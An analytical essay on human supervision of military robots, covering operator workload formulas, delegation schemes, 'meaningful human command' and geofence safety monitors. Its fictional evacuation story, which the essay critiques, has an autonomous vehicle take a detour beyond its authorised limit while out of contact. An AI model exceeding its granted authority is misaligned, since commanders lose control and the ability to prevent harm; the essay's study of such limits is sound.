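In practice robots have to wait for the operator, though the simple formula assumes that he is ready the moment a robot needs him. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009), a set of course slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divides this waiting into the time the operator takes to understand and solve the robot's problem, the time he is busy with other robots, and the time before he responds to the new situation.

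In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) simulated one person supervising several identical, independent drones. Counting the time drones spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted number one person could supervise by up to 67 percent. Most of the delay occurred because the operator lost awareness of the situation. They also tested a highly automated system using management by exception, in which the operator steps in only for exceptions. This should have reduced the other two kinds of waiting, but lost awareness alone still lowered the prediction by 36 percent. A 36 percent cut would reduce the five supply robots to three, and a 67 percent cut would reduce them to one.

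The waits can go into the formula as extra interaction time. If the operator needs another minute on each visit to notice the request and work out what has happened since he last looked, each visit takes two minutes, and the formula gives 4/2 + 1 = 3 robots. Automation that helps the robot drive doesn't shorten that extra minute, but a better display or a clear message from the robot about what it needs might.

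A full schedule also has no room for delays. If the operator of five robots spends three minutes instead of one on robot C, which is stuck in a ditch, the other four each wait two extra minutes, a total delay of eight minutes. With only four robots, he would have a spare minute in every five, and the total delay would be four minutes. A commander who expects trouble should therefore give her operators fewer robots than the formula allows.

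### What happened when people tried it

Crandall and colleagues tested how well robots perform when neglected, using forty students who had never driven them. Each student guided simulated robots through mazes in three ten-minute sessions, using two of three methods: steering with a joystick, telling the robot what to do at the next junction, or giving it a series of points to visit. Between turns with one robot, the students had to steer a second robot or do two-digit sums, so that they could not keep watching the first. After thirty seconds of neglect, robots following a series of points still worked at about 40 percent of capacity, while the others were at or near zero. Students could therefore leave robots following points alone for longer, but the joystick brought a robot to its best performance fastest, and that best was higher than with a series of points.

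The researchers then put a real robot in a condemned building, with eight students playing the video game *Tetris* between turns controlling it. The robot's performance again held up better under neglect when it had a series of points to follow, but it reached higher performance when it took instructions junction by junction. This was partly because it could not determine its own position precisely, so it could not always match a point on the operator's map to the right place in the building. A longer list of instructions saves the operator's attention only if the robot can carry them out accurately.

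In a third study, the researchers measured neglect and interaction times with 13 people and used them to predict how 24 others would do with three robots each. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes, with robots that mostly needed instructions at every junction, people finished much faster than predicted because the formula wrongly assumed that every robot works independently. They had parked their robots in different parts of the maze and ignored any that had no goal nearby. Soldiers may find similar shortcuts, for example by leaving a robot under cover while they bring another one forward. Each combination of maze and team had only 9 to 15 runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

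More recent experiments suggest that the usual error is in the other direction. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into the time a robot can actually manage alone and the time its operator thinks it can. In tests, the two most common formulas both overestimated how many robots people could run. The robot's ability set the upper limit, and people fell further below it as their estimates of how long the robot could manage alone became less accurate.

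If the supply robot can work unattended for four minutes but its operator doesn't trust it and returns after two, he can run only three robots instead of five. If he trusts it too much and returns after six, he has time for seven, but each robot spends two minutes of every seven in trouble. On average, two of the seven are in trouble at any moment, so he gets no more useful work than from five. Better software won't let the distrustful operator run more robots until he trusts it enough to leave each robot alone for longer.

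In the doctoral thesis *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) adds that the older models apply only when the operator deals with robots one at a time. They do not fit an order such as "all robots return to the rear", which takes one interaction no matter how many robots receive it.

The US Army Research Laboratory has tested putting another layer of software between the operator and the robots. In its RoboLeader experiments, a program supervises several vehicles under a person's authority and suggests changes of plan when something unexpected happens. Over many studies, the researchers simulated surveillance, policing and convoys, and varied the program's errors, its autonomy and the difficulty of the task. In the most recent convoy studies that Barnes and colleagues describe, operators supervised an uncrewed ground vehicle,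 a drone and a crewed vehicle while watching for threats all round their own vehicle, and RoboLeader proposed new routes when the situation changed.

Short written reasons for these proposals made operators less likely to misuse the automation, while unnecessary information made their performance worse. Throughout the programme, results also depended on operators' experience with video games, spatial ability and confidence in controlling their own attention, and the researchers conclude that training should suit the individual. An army that set a single ratio of robots to operators would ignore these differences.

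RoboLeader reduces the number of things the operator has to follow, but he also has to check the routes it proposes. If he approves every one, the program is in practice choosing the routes, but if he works each one out again himself, he saves little time.

### What the formula leaves out

Barnes and colleagues doubt that neglect and interaction times are very useful in battle. They help only if an operator can predict when each robot will need him, and combat often makes that impossible. If shells land along the whole route, all five supply robots may need help at once. If helping each one takes a minute, the last waits four minutes under fire. The formula works only when the robots need help at different times, and an enemy will try to make them all need it at once.

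Neglect time is also an average. A robot that can work alone for seven minutes on half its runs and one minute on the other half has an average neglect time of four minutes. An operator who returns every four minutes will leave it in trouble for three minutes on half its runs.

More seriously, the formula accounts for attention but not for the harm an unattended robot can do. It gives the same result for five robots carrying water and five carrying wounded soldiers. If five robots are each unattended for four minutes out of every five, they accumulate four unattended robot-hours per hour of work. If a robot makes one dangerous mistake per hundred unattended hours, the group will make one about every 25 hours. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on whether a mistake is likely to lose a load of water or kill someone.

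The commander can allow for this by changing the threshold from the time before the robot's work gets worse to the time before a mistake could hurt someone. The supply robot travels 100 metres a minute. If its route runs 100 metres from a track used by ambulances, a wrong turn could put it on the track within a minute, so the operator should not leave it unattended for longer than that. With one minute of neglect and one minute of attention, he can run two robots instead of five, although their driving is no worse. If the commander has a dependable way to keep the robots off the track, the operator can go back to running five.

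## Giving a robot its task: detailed plans or the commander's intent

A commander sending a supply robot to a platoon can dictate every turn, or she can order it to deliver ammunition by nine o'clock and leave the route to its software. A detailed plan lets her predict where the robot will be at any moment, but the plan is no use once the robot reaches a washed-out culvert. If she specifies only the delivery and the deadline, the robot can look for another route, but she can predict less of what it will do.

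### One order in five forms

In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller starts from how people delegate to each other. The supervisor keeps overall responsibility and gives the subordinate a "window of control authority". A wider window saves the supervisor more work. She has to know what the subordinate can do, and give more detailed instructions where she doubts those abilities. The two also need a common language for tasks, goals and limits.

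Miller, a researcher at the American firm Smart Information Flow Technologies, lists five ways to delegate, each of which gives the subordinate a different duty. The table arranges them roughly from narrow to wide and applies them to the supply robot.

| Method | Order to the supply robot | The robot's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Take the east track to the culvert, turn left along the hedge and stop at the platoon's trench." | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
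| Things required | "On the way, stop at the aid post and collect the empty stretchers." | Do them if possible, or report |
| Things forbidden | "Do not use the ambulance track." | Avoid them if possible, or report |
| Goal | "Get the ammunition to the platoon by 21:00." | Achieve it by any available means, or report |
| Priorities | "Staying hidden matters more than speed." | Choose whatever does best by these priorities |

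If the platoon has pulled back, a robot given only a plan will follow it to the empty trench. A robot given only a goal will head for the platoon's new position if it has been told where that is, but it might use the ambulance track, because its order allows "any available means". Commanders can avoid both problems by combining the methods. For example, the order might set the goal, forbid the ambulance track, and fix the route only as far as the culvert. Miller calls this last instruction a partial plan, because the robot works out the rest.

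Priorities are useful when a commander has to give orders well before she knows what the robot will meet, but the robot can use them only if somebody turns them into numbers. Suppose each route gets one penalty point per minute of travel, plus five per minute in view of a ridge that the enemy holds, and the robot takes the route with the fewest points. The track takes 20 minutes, 4 of them in view, so it gets 20 + 20 = 40 points. A path through the wood takes 30 minutes, 1 of them in view, so it gets 30 + 5 = 35, and the robot takes the path. If the platoon is almost out of ammunition, the commander might raise the travel penalty to three points per minute. The track then gets 80 points and the path 95, so the robot takes the track. The robot's choice changes when the travel penalty passes 1.5 points per minute, and few commanders could say whether it should be 1.4 or 1.6.

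Miller and his colleagues used numerical importance ratings to share out capacity on a battlefield radio network. In one example, a request for weather information gets a rating of 0.2, but 0.8 if a reconnaissance task needs the information from a particular satellite for a particular division. The software applies the first rule that fits, so the specific rule has to come before the general one.

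The system also handles disagreement between levels of command. In another example, a junior commander's rules give a request a value of 0.9, but her superior's rules override hers and lower it to 0.5. The commander above them both gives it 0.7 and has chosen to average that with the 0.5, so the final value is 0.6. A supply robot that serves several units would need something similar, because each platoon considers its own ammunition requests urgent.

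### The playbook

Miller's best-known design is based on sport, where a coach calls a named play and trained players know what it involves. His team worked with Honeywell Laboratories to build a prototype "playbook" for planning missions by uncrewed combat aircraft. The planner chooses a play such as "Airfield Denial". The software already has a model of this task, in which the aircraft fly in, attack and fly out, and may first have to suppress air defences. The planner then marks a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point on a map.

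After these five choices, the planner can press "Finish Plan" and let the software work out the rest, or he can set more details himself, such as whether the aircraft fly in formation or spread out, how high they climb and which points they pass. The software checks that the plan is feasible and reports problems, such as a target too far away for the aircraft's fuel. A supply play could work the same way, with the load, destination and deadline as required choices and the route as an optional one.

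The prototype accepted only plans and required items. Miller expected it would need small changes to accept goals or forbidden items. He had not yet run rigorous tests with operators, and he warned that delegating to a poorly trained or mismatched subordinate can create more work than it saves.

Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, including Miller, then tested a simple playbook in three experiments, reported in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (2005). People supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opposing robots. They could use plays, steer robots from point to point, or do both. Delegation raised the success rate and shortened missions when people could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. People did best when they could switch between plays and manual control,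 though this slightly increased their workload.

The third experiment compared eight versions of the interface, which Furukawa describes in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*. Some allowed only point-to-point control, some offered plays such as "patrol border", and some offered "superplays" that coordinated a group. Depending on the version, a command went to one robot, all of them, or any number the operator picked. People performed better with the flexible versions when they had four robots, but not when they had eight.

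Furukawa, who took part in the study, thought that choosing among so many options took up too much of the operator's attention. He simulated an operator a thousand times for each interface and team size, and the most flexible version again produced a high workload with eight robots. But he had assumed that operators take longer to decide when they have more options, and that they have to step in more often with eight robots. The simulation therefore shows that his explanation is plausible but does not confirm it. If he is right, commanders should give operators who control many robots a short list of plays.

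Later systems use larger teams of robots. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that combines plays with software that assigns vehicles and plans their routes. In the evaluation, operators managed a dozen simulated vehicles defending a base. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) describes an exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021 in which one person could deploy a swarm and achieve the mission's goals. The researchers measured only two swarm commanders, both trained members of their team, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary soldier could do.

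A play helps only when it fits the situation. An operator without a suitable play can steer the robot from point to point, as people did in the capture-the-flag game, but not when the robot is out of radio contact. The robot would then have to work out for itself what the commander would want.

### From human control to human command

Under mission command, human subordinates act on the commander's intent. The U.S. Army has tried to extend this approach to machines. The Army's *Army Futures leveraging mission command for effective Soldier, robot teams* describes a programme to fit robots into the "intent, trust and understanding cycle", so that soldiers don't have to spend most of their attention operating them.

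In April 2026, Hepworth and colleagues proposed replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command" and applying the new phrase to every military use of AI.

They begin with the conflict they see between control and autonomy. They define meaningful human control as an operator directly overseeing a system and being able to intervene in it. They argue that an army loses much of the benefit of buying autonomous robots if it requires someone to watch them constantly. This is a fair criticism of constant supervision, but the training, testing and accountability that they also count as parts of control don't require anyone to watch the robot while it works. They also accept that control need not mean remote steering. Their argument therefore counts against a strict version of meaningful human control more than against the idea as a whole.

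They argue that constant supervision is impractical in war. An enemy can jam a radio link or use it to attack the system, and an army loses the advantage of fast machines if a person has to approve each step. The radio link danger affects nearly all battlefield robots, but speed matters little for a supply robot that can wait for an answer.

Hepworth and colleagues point out that armies already direct subordinates they cannot watch. Responsibility for what a platoon does runs up the chain of command, even when no senior officer could have stopped it. Hepworth's group thinks the same chain can cover robots, with a whole team's procedures and checks in place of a single operator who has a stop button. But armies rely on this arrangement because they have trained their officers for years and can punish them, whereas with a robot they can punish only the people around it.

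The last step requires a robot to act on a commander's intent. Hepworth and colleagues expect that once the intent is in a form a machine can process, the robot will break the mission into parts and even delegate some of them to other machines. The whole proposal depends on this step, which has the least evidence behind it. The researchers acknowledge that armies still mostly steer their robots remotely, and their first requirement for meaningful human command is that robots become more autonomous.

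If all four steps hold, the commander decides what the robot should achieve and why, and the robot decides how to do it within limits that testers have certified. Hepworth and colleagues call this "human command, AI-supported control". It still requires a lot of communication, much of it before the robot leaves, because the commander has to learn what the robot can do and the robot has to confirm its orders and propose plans.

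### Devitt's directives

Devitt (2023), a philosopher and cognitive scientist, had already used the phrase in a chapter also titled *Meaningful Human Command*, but she meant something closer to a contract. She asked whether a commander could take responsibility for a machine's actions by making the decisions beforehand, when the machines act too fast for people to follow, too slowly to hold their attention, or in numbers too large to track.

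Devitt models her proposal on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide for themselves. A commander would prepare an "advance control directive" with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. In simulation, they would slow down a fast system, such as a defence against cyberattacks, until people could examine each decision, and speed up a slow one, such as an undersea surveillance craft. The signed directive would describe the machine, the conditions in which it may work, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. Devitt's less controversial examples include rules for robots that enter tunnels to find trapped miners.

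Devitt argues that a commander's signature means little if the commander has seen only part of the relevant information, just as a patient's consent may be invalid if the doctor left out the risks. She acknowledges that advance care directives have helped some patients, but that much evidence shows they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illness does not follow the plan. She expects machines to be easier to plan for because people can restrict what machines do. The machine she describes cannot change its mind about the directive or depart from the actions it authorises.

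The two proposals therefore give a robot different amounts of freedom in unforeseen situations. Under Devitt's directive, the robot may do only what the commander and her experts have authorised. Hepworth and colleagues want it to use initiative in support of the commander's intent, and they wrote a story to show how.

### The casualty evacuation

In this fictional case, a loitering munition hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious and in need of surgery. Enemy air defences make a helicopter too risky, and a ground evacuation with a human crew would take more soldiers out of the fight. The commander decides to send the casualty to hospital in an autonomous ground vehicle.

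She tells the robot aloud what she wants, and it offers her three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, where the enemy could easily see it. The second runs off-road under partial tree cover, where debris may block the way. The third is well hidden but steep and slow, and might exhaust the robot's battery. She chooses the second and tells the robot to put concealment before speed. If its risk of detection rises above normal limits, it must report at once. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5 percent to the expected travel time, she tells it to "notify me with a recommendation". The robot repeats the main points of the order back to her.

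In Miller's terms, the commander has set a goal, chosen a partial plan, ranked two priorities and required certain reports. On a trip expected to take an hour, the robot can leave the route without reporting if the detour adds no more than three minutes.

On the way, dry ground throws up more dust than expected. The robot slows down so that the dust doesn't give it away, which adds 2 to 3 percent to the travel time, or 72 to 108 seconds on an hour's trip. It makes this decision itself and sends a short message, and the commander agrees.

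Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The only suitable detour adds 7 percent, or 4 minutes 12 seconds, which is 72 seconds over the limit. The robot sends a message about the detour and reports that the casualty is stable, but the message does not get through. It sends a second message that it is in a communications dead zone and is going ahead at once. The commander receives the news when the robot is partway round and approves the detour, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

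### Did the robot disobey?

Read literally, the order required the robot to notify the commander and make a recommendation, but not to wait for her answer. The robot tried to notify her as soon as it knew the size of the detour, so on this reading it did what it could.

But people normally make recommendations to someone who will decide. If the commander had only wanted to know where the robot was going, she could have asked for a report. Hepworth and colleagues also treat the 5 percent as a limit on the robot's authority. They describe the detour as originally unapproved, and their commander notes that the robot exceeded its risk threshold.

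The robot therefore broke a limit that the order implied but did not state, in a situation the order did not cover. Miller's scheme has the same gap. Under four of his five methods, a subordinate that cannot do what it was told has to report, which does not help when it cannot reach the commander. The commander could have closed the gap by adding one sentence to the order: "If you can't reach me within a minute, take any detour that adds less than 10 percent, and otherwise stop under cover and keep trying." She has to choose this fallback behaviour before the robot leaves.

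The order is also unclear about whether the 5 percent applies to each detour or to all of them together. If it applies to each, the robot could take five detours of 4 percent and arrive 20 percent late without having to report any of them.

Suppose that the casualty dies two minutes before the robot reaches the hospital. Without the detour, he would have arrived alive. The detour may still have been a good choice, because the tree had closed the planned route, and waiting for a signal or turning back might have taken longer. But the commander may have had information that the robot lacked, such as that engineers with a chainsaw were 300 metres from the tree, or that an ambulance could have met the robot halfway. She had asked for a recommendation so that she could use such information, which the robot could not include in its calculation.

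The death also shows that the commander's later approval is weak evidence. She will probably approve the detour if she hears that the soldier survived, but may not if she hears that he died, even though the robot made the same decision on the same information. A fairer test is whether she would have approved the detour if the first message had reached her.

Suppose instead that the detour runs through a minefield that the commander's own engineers laid that morning and nobody added to the robot's map. The robot still calculates that the path is 7 percent longer and well hidden, and that the casualty is stable. The commander's intent was to save the soldier, stay under cover and avoid delay. She did not mention mines, and a human driver would not have needed her to. The driver might have missed the minefield too, but he might have noticed a warning sign or wondered why the path had no fresh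 tracks.

In this version, approval afterwards may come too late. If the robot reaches the mines one minute into the detour and contact returns after two, it is already among them. If contact returns sooner, the commander can still save the casualty, but only if she checks her map before replying.

She should therefore list travel time among the priorities, because the robot can weigh an extra minute against a better-hidden path. Ground that nobody has checked for mines should be forbidden, through a movement limit that the robot's software enforces with or without a radio link. In the minefield case, a robot with this limit would have stopped at the tree. The drawback is that it would also have stopped in the original story, where the detour was safe.

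### Bunker's test

Robert Bunker, an American security scholar, asked in 2020 how far the principles of mission command can apply to machines. In his introduction, reprinted in Small Wars Journal's *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020), he argues that mission command is "solely meant for human-to-human" use. He writes that humans feel love, fear and camaraderie, and that machines do not.

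According to Viher's (2020) review of Bunker's paper in the Croatian journal *Strategos*, Bunker found that only two of the seven principles in the U.S. Army's doctrine, competence and risk acceptance, fully apply to machines, because software can calculate both. Mutual trust does not apply, since it is partly emotional and grows out of shared experience. The other four apply in part. A machine can share an understanding of a situation's logic but not of its moral side. It can follow intent, carry out mission orders and use initiative only when the problem is mathematically well defined. As the situation becomes more complex, its decisions become much worse than a person's.

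Hepworth and colleagues reassessed six of the principles, leaving out competence, and reached more favourable results:

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | In part | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | In part | Yes |
| Mission orders | In part | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | In part | Yes, within set bounds |
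| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

They cite recent advances in AI, and six years of progress give them some reason for optimism. But they base much of the reassessment on the evacuation story, and the robot in it follows the commander's intent because they invented it to do so. The story shows what a robot would have to do to satisfy the principles, but somebody still has to build and test one.

They agree with Bunker that a commander can have confidence in a machine that has performed well, but that the machine does not trust her in return. They think this one-way confidence may be enough for a mission like this one. That seems right for carrying a casualty, although one-way confidence lacks a benefit of mutual trust between people. A lieutenant who trusts her colonel will tell him that his plan is bad, and he will listen because he trusts her.

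Both assessments rate the robot too highly on risk acceptance. The robot in the story estimates how likely the enemy is to see it on each route, but the commander decides that the casualty should run that risk. Even when a robot calculates a risk, a person should decide whether to accept it on someone else's behalf.

Bunker's distinction between well-defined and complex problems is more useful in practice than a yes or no for each principle. Finding the quickest path with no more than four minutes in view of the ridge is a well-defined problem. Deciding whether to risk revealing the unit's position to save one badly wounded soldier is a complex one, which the commander should settle herself before the robot leaves. The Association of the United States Army (AUSA), which published the paper, says Bunker wanted "a full-on review" of how machines would work under mission command. Viher adds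 that Bunker recommended testing the ideas in simulations, exercises and wargames.

### Objections to commanding a machine by intent

A robot may misread what its commander wants. Hepworth and colleagues accept that nobody can predict everything an AI-enabled robot will do. They propose shaping its decisions with built-in constraints and preferences that reflect the legal, ethical and military considerations its commander must respect. Commanders would learn the robots' limits by training with them. In the evacuation, the robot also repeats its orders and reports what it is doing, so the commander can check that it has understood.

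These precautions would catch some mistakes. But repeating an order shows only that the robot has recorded the words, and the difficulty in the story came from something the order did not cover. The commander would learn more by asking the robot what it would do if a tree blocked the track and the radio failed. Hepworth and colleagues concede that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side, and that a machine's understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". Until someone can measure it, a commander has to judge a robot's understanding by how it has behaved in tests.

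People can also misread the robot. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because its software gives too much weight to a familiar radio beacon. The soldiers might decide that the vehicle has grown attached to him and treat it like a military dog. The habit becomes dangerous when the sergeant leads an assault and the vehicle follows him, carrying the platoon's ammunition.

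Another objection is that nobody can hold a robot to account. Hepworth and colleagues reply that nobody needs to, because people decided to build, certify and send it, so there is always a chain of human responsibility. In the evacuation, the commander answers for choosing the robot, the route and the wording of the order. The people who certified the robot answer for whether it was fit to make the decisions left to it.

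This reply identifies who is responsible but does not ensure that they had a fair chance to prevent the harm. Devitt warns of the "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a complex system they could neither understand nor influence. A commander who has never seen the robot deal with a blocked track is close to that position. The long hours of simulation and the expert advice that Devitt proposes would give her a better basis for accepting responsibility, but no unit could repeat them for each casualty. An army could do most of the simulation and consultation once for each type of mission, leaving the commander to add the day's route, limits and priorities.

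The remaining objection is that approving a decision afterwards is not controlling it. Hepworth and colleagues place the control earlier, in the certified limits and the commander's intent, and they compare the detour to what the commander would expect from a human subordinate. This is a good answer for the decision to slow down, because the robot stayed within the authority she had given it. Her order already covered that decision, even though she was not steering.

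It is a weaker answer for the detour, because there the robot exceeded its authority. Hepworth and colleagues treat lost contact as a reason for the robot to relax the commander's constraints and act more autonomously. That may save the casualty when a hill blocks the signal, but it would also let an enemy with a jammer loosen the robot's limits whenever he liked. The commander can prevent this by deciding in advance which limits the robot may relax when it loses contact, such as a few minutes of travel time, and which it must keep, such as the edge of a minefield.

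## Limits on where and when the robot may move

A robot that stores the edge of a minefield as a movement limit can avoid the mines even when an enemy has jammed its radio. Such limits also address the more basic concern of a robot "wandering off the battlefield," which Lieutenant General Robert Rasch, director of the US Army's Rapid Capabilities and Critical Technologies Office, raised with Breaking Defense.

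A geofence is a virtual boundary that software compares with a vehicle's position. Yu and Scheidegger (2025) explain in *PCARNN-DCBF* that a geofence governs where a vehicle may operate, while lane keeping and collision avoidance govern how it drives within that area.

### Kinds of limit

Commanders can choose from six main kinds of limit, and each resembles something that armies already use for people.

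| Limit | Order to a robot | Counterpart for human units |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted area | "Stay inside this field." | A unit's assigned area, with its boundaries |
| Forbidden area | "Keep out of the mortar position." | A marked minefield |
| Corridor or route | "Keep within 20 metres of the east track." | A route or an axis of advance |
| Line to hold at | "Do not cross the stream until I signal." | A phase line |
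| Time limit | "Be off the track by 21:00." | The timings in an order |
| Maximum distance | "Stay within 50 metres of the lead truck." | The interval between vehicles in a convoy |

Designers have considered most of these limits for years. The Robotic Systems Joint Project Office's *UGV Control Interoperability Profile (IOP), Version 0* (2011), a guide to controllers for American ground robots, lets the operator set a corridor width, start and end times, and a top speed. The operator can also tell the robot to stop at a waypoint and wait for him, or set the minimum and maximum distance at which it follows another vehicle. The guide left the details of corridors and timings to later versions.

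Sometimes radio range, rather than the commander's decision, limits how far a robot can move from its control vehicle. In a report by AFCEA, an American association for military communications, US general Coffman expected robots and their control vehicles to work 1,500 to 2,000 metres apart in dense forest "on a good day". A commander who wants to be able to stop the robot by radio has to keep it within radio range.

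Armies draw lines on maps so that units can move without asking their neighbours each time. The Department of the Army's *FM 3-90 Tactics* (2023) has an appendix on these "control measures", with separate examples for attacks, pursuits and area defences. An earlier edition includes phase lines, the axis of advance and the limit of advance, which is the line where an attacking unit halts.

A lieutenant can see the stream that marks her phase line, so she will stop at the water even if her map puts the stream in the wrong place. A robot normally works from coordinates, so an error in its estimated position has the same effect as moving the line.

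Time limits need careful wording, because "stop at 21:00" and "be off the track by 21:00" are different orders. A robot that stops on the track at 21:00 obeys the first but breaks the second. To obey the second, a supply robot that covers 100 metres a minute and is 600 metres from the nearest exit has to start leaving by 20:54. The evacuation robot's 5 percent allowance was also a time limit, though it only required a report.

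### How a robot obeys a boundary

Suppose a scout robot may not leave a field. Its software has to do four things, many times a second.

The robot first estimates its position, usually by combining satellite navigation with motion sensors. In *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026), a full-size off-road vehicle received 100 position measurements a second, so at 5 metres a second it would move 5 centimetres between measurements.

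Next the software compares this position with the boundary. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes three common ways to draw one: a polygon with coordinates for each corner, a rectangle between two latitudes and two longitudes, or a point and a distance. For a polygon, the software can draw a straight line from the robot out past the boundary and count the edges it crosses. An odd number means the robot is inside. The software also calculates the distance to the nearest edge, which is positive when the robot is inside and negative when it is outside.

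The third task is to predict the robot's path, because a robot can be inside the boundary and already certain to cross it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit the wall yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. A geofence therefore has to act while the robot can still stop or turn. The monitor for an autonomous aircraft in *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) has one threshold for the distance to the boundary and another for the time left before reaching it. It also receives the navigation system's estimate of its accuracy.

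The robot also needs a safeguard that can override its driving software, which engineers call run-time assurance. The main software, which may be large and may use machine learning, proposes each movement. A small, separate monitor checks whether the robot could still stay within its limits after that movement. If it couldn't, a simple backup controller brakes or turns instead. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that such a monitor is necessary because testing beforehand cannot cover everything a learning system will meet in an open environment.

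Hobbs and colleagues point out that the monitor is easier to verify than the main software because it does not have to work out how to do the job well. The army can also update the main software without verifying the monitor again. They warn, however, that the monitor's guarantees are only as reliable as its model of the vehicle, and that the main software still needs to be checked.

Fighter pilots already rely on the same arrangement. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted to him three times by radio. At the third call, the aircraft's automatic monitor predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The radio calls failed because they needed the pilot to respond, but the monitor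 was on board and could work the controls directly.

For the same reason, Yu and Scheidegger want only the vehicle's onboard controller to operate the brakes and steering. An outside service may send a new boundary or request a stop, but the controller checks the request and carries it out.

### How wide the safety margin has to be

A robot driving straight at a boundary has to begin its stop some way short of it. During the delay before the brakes act, it covers its speed times the delay. While it brakes steadily to a halt, its average speed is half its starting speed, and the braking takes the starting speed divided by the rate of braking. Multiplying the two gives speed² / (2 × braking). The robot may also be closer to the boundary than it calculates, so the position error goes on top:

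margin = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) + position error

A robot moving at 5 metres a second travels 5 metres during a 1-second delay and another 5 metres while braking at 2.5 metres per second squared. Adding a position error of 3 metres gives a margin of 13 metres. If an enemy jams satellite navigation and the error grows to 50 metres, the margin becomes 60 metres.

| Case | Delay | Braking | Position error | Margin |
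|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s, good navigation | 5 m | 5 m | 3 m | 13 m |
| 10 m/s, good navigation | 10 m | 20 m | 3 m | 33 m |
| 5 m/s on mud, braking at 1 m/s² | 5 m | 12.5 m | 3 m | 20.5 m |
| 5 m/s, navigation jammed | 5 m | 5 m | 50 m | 60 m |
| 1 m/s, navigation jammed | 1 m | 0.2 m | 50 m | 51.2 m |
| 5 m/s, an operator needs 30 seconds to stop it | 150 m | 5 m | 3 m | 158 m |

Slowing down helps much more in mud than under jamming. Under jamming, a robot that slows from 5 metres a second to 1 reduces its 60-metre margin by less than 9 metres, because nearly all of the margin is position error. The last row shows why the monitor has to be on the robot. If an operator had to stop it, most small fields would have no usable ground left.

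Jamming causes the most trouble when the robot is confined to a corridor. If the corridor is 100 metres wide and the robot's position estimate has a 50-metre error, the robot could be at either edge when the estimate puts it on the centreline. The commander has to widen the corridor, let the robot stop, or accept that it may stray outside.

The position error in the formula has to be close to a worst case, because with a typical error the robot would often be nearer the boundary than the margin allows. The robot also has to detect when its error has grown. If it loses satellite navigation and counts wheel turns instead, with an error of 2 percent of the distance driven, it may be 50 metres off after 2.5 kilometres, so its margin should widen as it drives. A false satellite signal is more dangerous than jamming, because the robot may be hundreds of metres from its calculated position while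 still reporting an error of 3 metres. The monitor then enforces the boundary in the wrong place. Comparing the satellite position with the wheel count can expose a sudden jump, but a slow drift is harder to catch.

An aeroplane cannot stop in flight, so its turning radius replaces the braking distance. In a level turn, the radius is speed² / (g × tan of the bank angle), where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. A small drone flying at 30 metres a second and banked at 45 degrees has a turning radius of about 92 metres. For a jet at 200 metres a second, banked at 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres.

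### Tests on aircraft and vehicles

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding recent test, which fitted a run-time assurance system called Guardrails to the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force uses to try out flight software. In September 2024 the jet flew fourteen test points over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California. A human pilot took the place of the autonomous software and tried to break the limits.

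Guardrails does not wait until the last moment and then seize the controls. It keeps calculating what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre now, which for the geofence is a level 180-degree turn, and how much room would be left. It then mixes the pilot's commands with those of the backup:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup

The weight λ is e^(−βh), where h is the room left and β sets how early the system intervenes. With β at 1, λ is about 0.05 when h is 3, so the pilot flies almost freely. λ rises to 0.61 when h is 0.5 and to 1 when h is 0.

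In one test the pilot flew straight at the geofence. After about 25 seconds, Guardrails began to bank the aircraft, turning it parallel to the boundary. For about the next 25 seconds the pilot tried to roll towards the forbidden side, and the system cancelled nearly all of the roll. In another test, the pilot repeatedly tried to breach a geofence, an altitude floor and a g-force limit for ten minutes. The aircraft stayed inside the geofence and above the floor, but it exceeded the g-limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded less precisely than the modelled ones. Singletary and colleagues also describe earlier outdoor flights in which a four-rotor drone stopped from over 100 kilometres an hour without crossing a vertical geofence.

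The fourteen tests are strong evidence that a monitor can keep a fast vehicle inside a boundary when someone is trying to cross it. They are weaker evidence of reliability, because a system that fails one test in twenty would still pass all fourteen about half the time. The test points also combined limits on position, altitude and g-force, so they do not show how the system would perform with false position data. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control passed between the pilot and the system, and the system intervened rather far above the minimum altitude. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the pilot less authority near the limit, but chose not to.

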